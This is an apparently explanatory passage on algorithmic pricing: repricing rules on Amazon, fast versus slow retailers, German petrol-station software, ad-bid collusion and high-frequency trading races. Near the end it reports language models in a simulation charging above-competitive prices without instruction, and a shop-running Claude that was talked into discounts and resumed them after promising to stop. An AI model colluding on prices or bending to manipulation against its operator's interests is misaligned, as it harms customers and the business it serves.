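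The simplest repricing rule is to undercut the cheapest rival by a small amount, down to a minimum price. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that sellers who started using repricing software lowered their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Undercutting exploits sellers who rarely change their prices, but if two sellers both use this rule, each keeps cutting its price in response to the other until at least one reaches its minimum.

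Repricing companies responded with a "resetting" rule, which also undercuts but raises the price from time to time, for example when the price reaches a lower limit. This exploits the undercutting rule, which stays just below its rival's price even when that price rises. Like a player steering a no-regret learner, the resetting rule gives up some profit now to influence what its rival does later.

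In an example based on Musolff's model, two sellers with no costs take turns setting whole-number prices. In each round, the cheaper one serves all $20-p$ customers at its price $p$. One seller always undercuts the other by 1. The other does the same, but raises its price back to 16 when its next cut would take it to 4.

1. The resetter charges 16. The undercutter's old price of 5 is still in force, so it serves every customer in this round.
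2. The undercutter moves up to 15, and the resetter replies with 14.
3. The two keep undercutting each other until the undercutter is back at 5.
4. The resetter returns to 16, which completes a cycle of 12 rounds.

The undercutter earns about 50 a round and the resetter about 38. Together they make 89% of what a monopolist would earn by charging 10 in every round. If both had been undercutters, they could have driven the price down to cost and earned nothing. The resetter exploits the undercutter's habit in a way that leaves both better off, while customers pay higher prices.

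A third kind of seller could exploit the resetter in turn by holding its price at 5. The resetter would go to 16 and stay there, selling nothing, while its rival earned 75 a round. The resetter would then have to lower its limit, its rival could price below the new limit, and the price would fall towards cost. Musolff uses a similar argument to prove that two resetters who choose their own limits end up pricing at cost when price steps are small. The undercutter in the cycle can't hold its price at 5 because its software can only follow the rival's price, so the sellers' limited choice of rules helps keep prices high.

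Undercutters and resetters each do best when the other type is common. In Musolff's long-run model, the population of sellers therefore settles at a mixture of the two, although prices keep cycling wherever a resetter meets an undercutter. Evidence from Amazon supports part of this account. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, rivals' prices and market prices both eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted resetting. That would slightly more than cancel the 9.67% fall in market prices after sellers adopted repricing, but the two figures come from different groups of products, so they don't track a single market over time.

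The published paper also reports that price cycles were relatively rare, even though every product in the sample had at least one seller using repricing software. Competition among more than two sellers may be one reason. If two of them undercut, they keep reacting to each other's low prices and ignore a third seller who tries to reset the price to a higher level.

Musolff's detection program probably missed some cycles. It required at least seven consecutive price cuts between peaks and at least four cycles in a row, so even a brief delay in Amazon's notifications could interrupt a recorded cycle. A seller can't be in an undercutting contest alone, so one test of the program's accuracy is whether it finds cycling sellers in pairs. When it found at least one cycling seller for a product, it found exactly two about 35% of the time. This is far more than chance would produce if the detections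 were independent, but it leaves many cases in which the program either missed a participant or flagged noise as a cycle.

### Fast and slow retailers

Prices can also settle at a high level because one seller reacts faster than another. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2023) studied five large US online retailers and found that some responded automatically to rivals and updated prices within an hour, while others updated daily or weekly. They reported in a draft of the paper that the retailer with daily updates charged 10% more than the fastest retailer for the same products, and those with weekly updates charged about 30% more.

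Suppose two retailers have no costs and each sells $10-3p+2q$ units, where $p$ is its own price and $q$ is its rival's. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 2.50 and earns 18.8. Now suppose one can always respond to the other's price before customers buy. The slower retailer has less to gain from cutting its price because it knows its rival will respond immediately.

| | Slow retailer | Fast retailer |
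|---|---|---|
| Price | 2.86 | 2.62 |
| Profit | 19.0 | 20.6 |

Both prices are higher than before, and the fast retailer gains the most. In a letter to the UK's competition authority, MacKay and Brown describe the slower rivals as "giving up" on price competition without collusion. The retailers' prices do not cycle, and the retailers do not threaten to punish each other.

The observed price differences fit this explanation but don't establish it, because slower retailers may also have higher costs or offer better service. If the explanation is right, slower firms could escape their disadvantage by buying faster software. The model would then no longer predict the same price gap, but prices would not necessarily return to the level of simultaneous competition.

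### German petrol stations

The German petrol market allows a before-and-after comparison because pricing software became widely available there in 2017 and stations have to report their price changes. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, had no list of stations that used the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more price changes a day or faster responses to competitors. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these measures changed suddenly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

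Stations that adopted the software may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from how many other stations of the same brand had adopted. Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), put the resulting increase in profit margins at about 15% in their summary, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*.

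Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, which suggests that the software affected competition and didn't just help stations predict demand. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted the software, and by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. Assad and colleagues (2020) had estimated smaller increases in an earlier draft, 9% overall and 28% in two-station markets where both stations adopted, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

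Where all stations adopted pricing algorithms, each became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to match an increase. Fast matching can keep prices high because it makes a price cut less profitable. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents a litre, earning €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and takes all the customers, it earns €160 an hour until the other matches the cut, and €80 an hour after that.

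| Time until the rival matches | Extra profit before the match | Time at the lower price that wipes it out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | €180 | 9 hours |
| 5 minutes | €5 | 15 minutes |

A fuel station whose rivals respond slowly can profit from cutting its price and raise it again later the same day. When both sides respond quickly, a cut is hardly worth making, so exploitation stops and drivers pay the higher price.

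The response to price cuts resembles the punishments that sustain collusion, but Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive conduct by any of the companies. Competing stations may also have bought the same program, which could coordinate their prices without either algorithm learning anything about the other. Harrington (2024) proposes a test of whether firms coordinated their decisions to adopt a developer's algorithm. The adopters' average price should rise with the number of adopters if they coordinated, but not if each decided independently. Applying that test to the German market would require knowing which stations bought which program.

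### When algorithms set both prices and advertising bids

Customers can pay less when sellers' algorithms learn to avoid competing. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) studies sellers whose learning algorithms choose both a price and an advertising bid. If the algorithms learn to bid less against each other, advertising becomes cheaper and sellers can afford to charge customers less. The marketplace that sells the advertising then bears some of the cost.

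According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*, AI-set prices rise above the competitive level when shoppers compare more products. Berman cites electronics as something people compare a lot, and says advertising matters more for toothpaste and toilet paper. A study that recorded only prices could therefore miss reduced competition in the advertising auction.

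### Speed races in financial markets

Escalation has been measured in high-frequency trading, although firms there compete on speed rather than on how well they model their opponents. When the price of a share or a related asset changes, other offers in the market are briefly out of date, and the first firm to react can trade at the old price before the offer is withdrawn. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim found that the median duration of one kind of opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, while its profitability stayed constant, according to the Richmond Fed. Firms therefore had to become much faster to make the same profit. One company reportedly spent $300 million on a cable route that cut 3 milliseconds from a round trip, according to the business school Chicago Booth. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill,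 2021) counts the races in nine weeks of London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including failed attempts to trade. A typical large company's share had 537 races a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and an average race was worth only about £2. The paper estimates that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share markets worldwide, though this does not measure what firms spend on competing. Other investors pay through worse prices, and the paper estimates that eliminating the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17%. Strategy cycles are unlikely in such a contest, because a faster system beats all slower ones. An exchange could end the race by processing orders in batches at short intervals, so that being a few microseconds ahead no longer mattered.

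### Language models as sellers

Language models can also set prices and negotiate, but experiments in simulated markets are a different kind of evidence from records of real sales. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had language models set prices for competing sellers in a simulated market. The models soon charged more than the competitive price without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how much more they charged, and their written reasoning included concerns about starting a price war. As in Klein's simulations, a formula simulated the customers, and no human manager could overrule the prices.

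In a small field trial in 2025, the AI company Anthropic let a version of its model Claude run a shop in its office for about a month. Employees exploited the model by repeatedly talking it into giving them discounts. After one of them questioned this policy, the model announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. The trial is weak evidence about how two language models would adapt to each other in an ordinary market, because the model was dealing with people, many of whom were probably more interested in testing it than in saving money. Newer models may also be harder to exploit.

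### Hidden algorithms and changing costs

Information about firms' pricing technology is rarely available, as Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets*. Without it, the same prices can have several explanations. If two sellers charge a stable high price, each may be deterring the other from price cuts, one may have adjusted to a faster rival, or both may be using the same developer's program. Regulators would need a different remedy in each case.

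Changes in cost can also produce prices that look like a cycle of undercutting and resetting. Suppose a petrol station always adds 10 cents a litre to its wholesale cost. If that cost jumps by 12 cents once a month and then drifts down again, the station's price will follow the same sawtooth pattern even if it has no competitors. A researcher with cost data could tell the two apart, because the station's margin stays constant when only costs change but rises and falls in a real cycle.

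When costs are unknown, rapid alternation between two rivals is better evidence of strategic behaviour than a monthly pattern, because wholesale costs and the value of a click seldom change every few minutes. But rapid alternation doesn't establish that either side is learning. Overture's autobidders produced their sawtooth by following a fixed rule, and two Amazon sellers' prices can cycle for months without either seller changing its software settings.

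An observer would have to follow the successive versions that rival firms deploy to find out whether the algorithms themselves cycle or escalate. None of these market records covers successive versions over a long period. The closest case is the move from undercutting to resetting on Amazon, but that is only one step of adaptation. Economists also can't repeat the test that microbiologists do with frozen bacteria, because a firm's old pricing program is usually private and the customers and competitors it faced have changed. A company that kept its old versions could run them against its current one in a simulated market, but the result would depend on how well the simulation represented its rivals.
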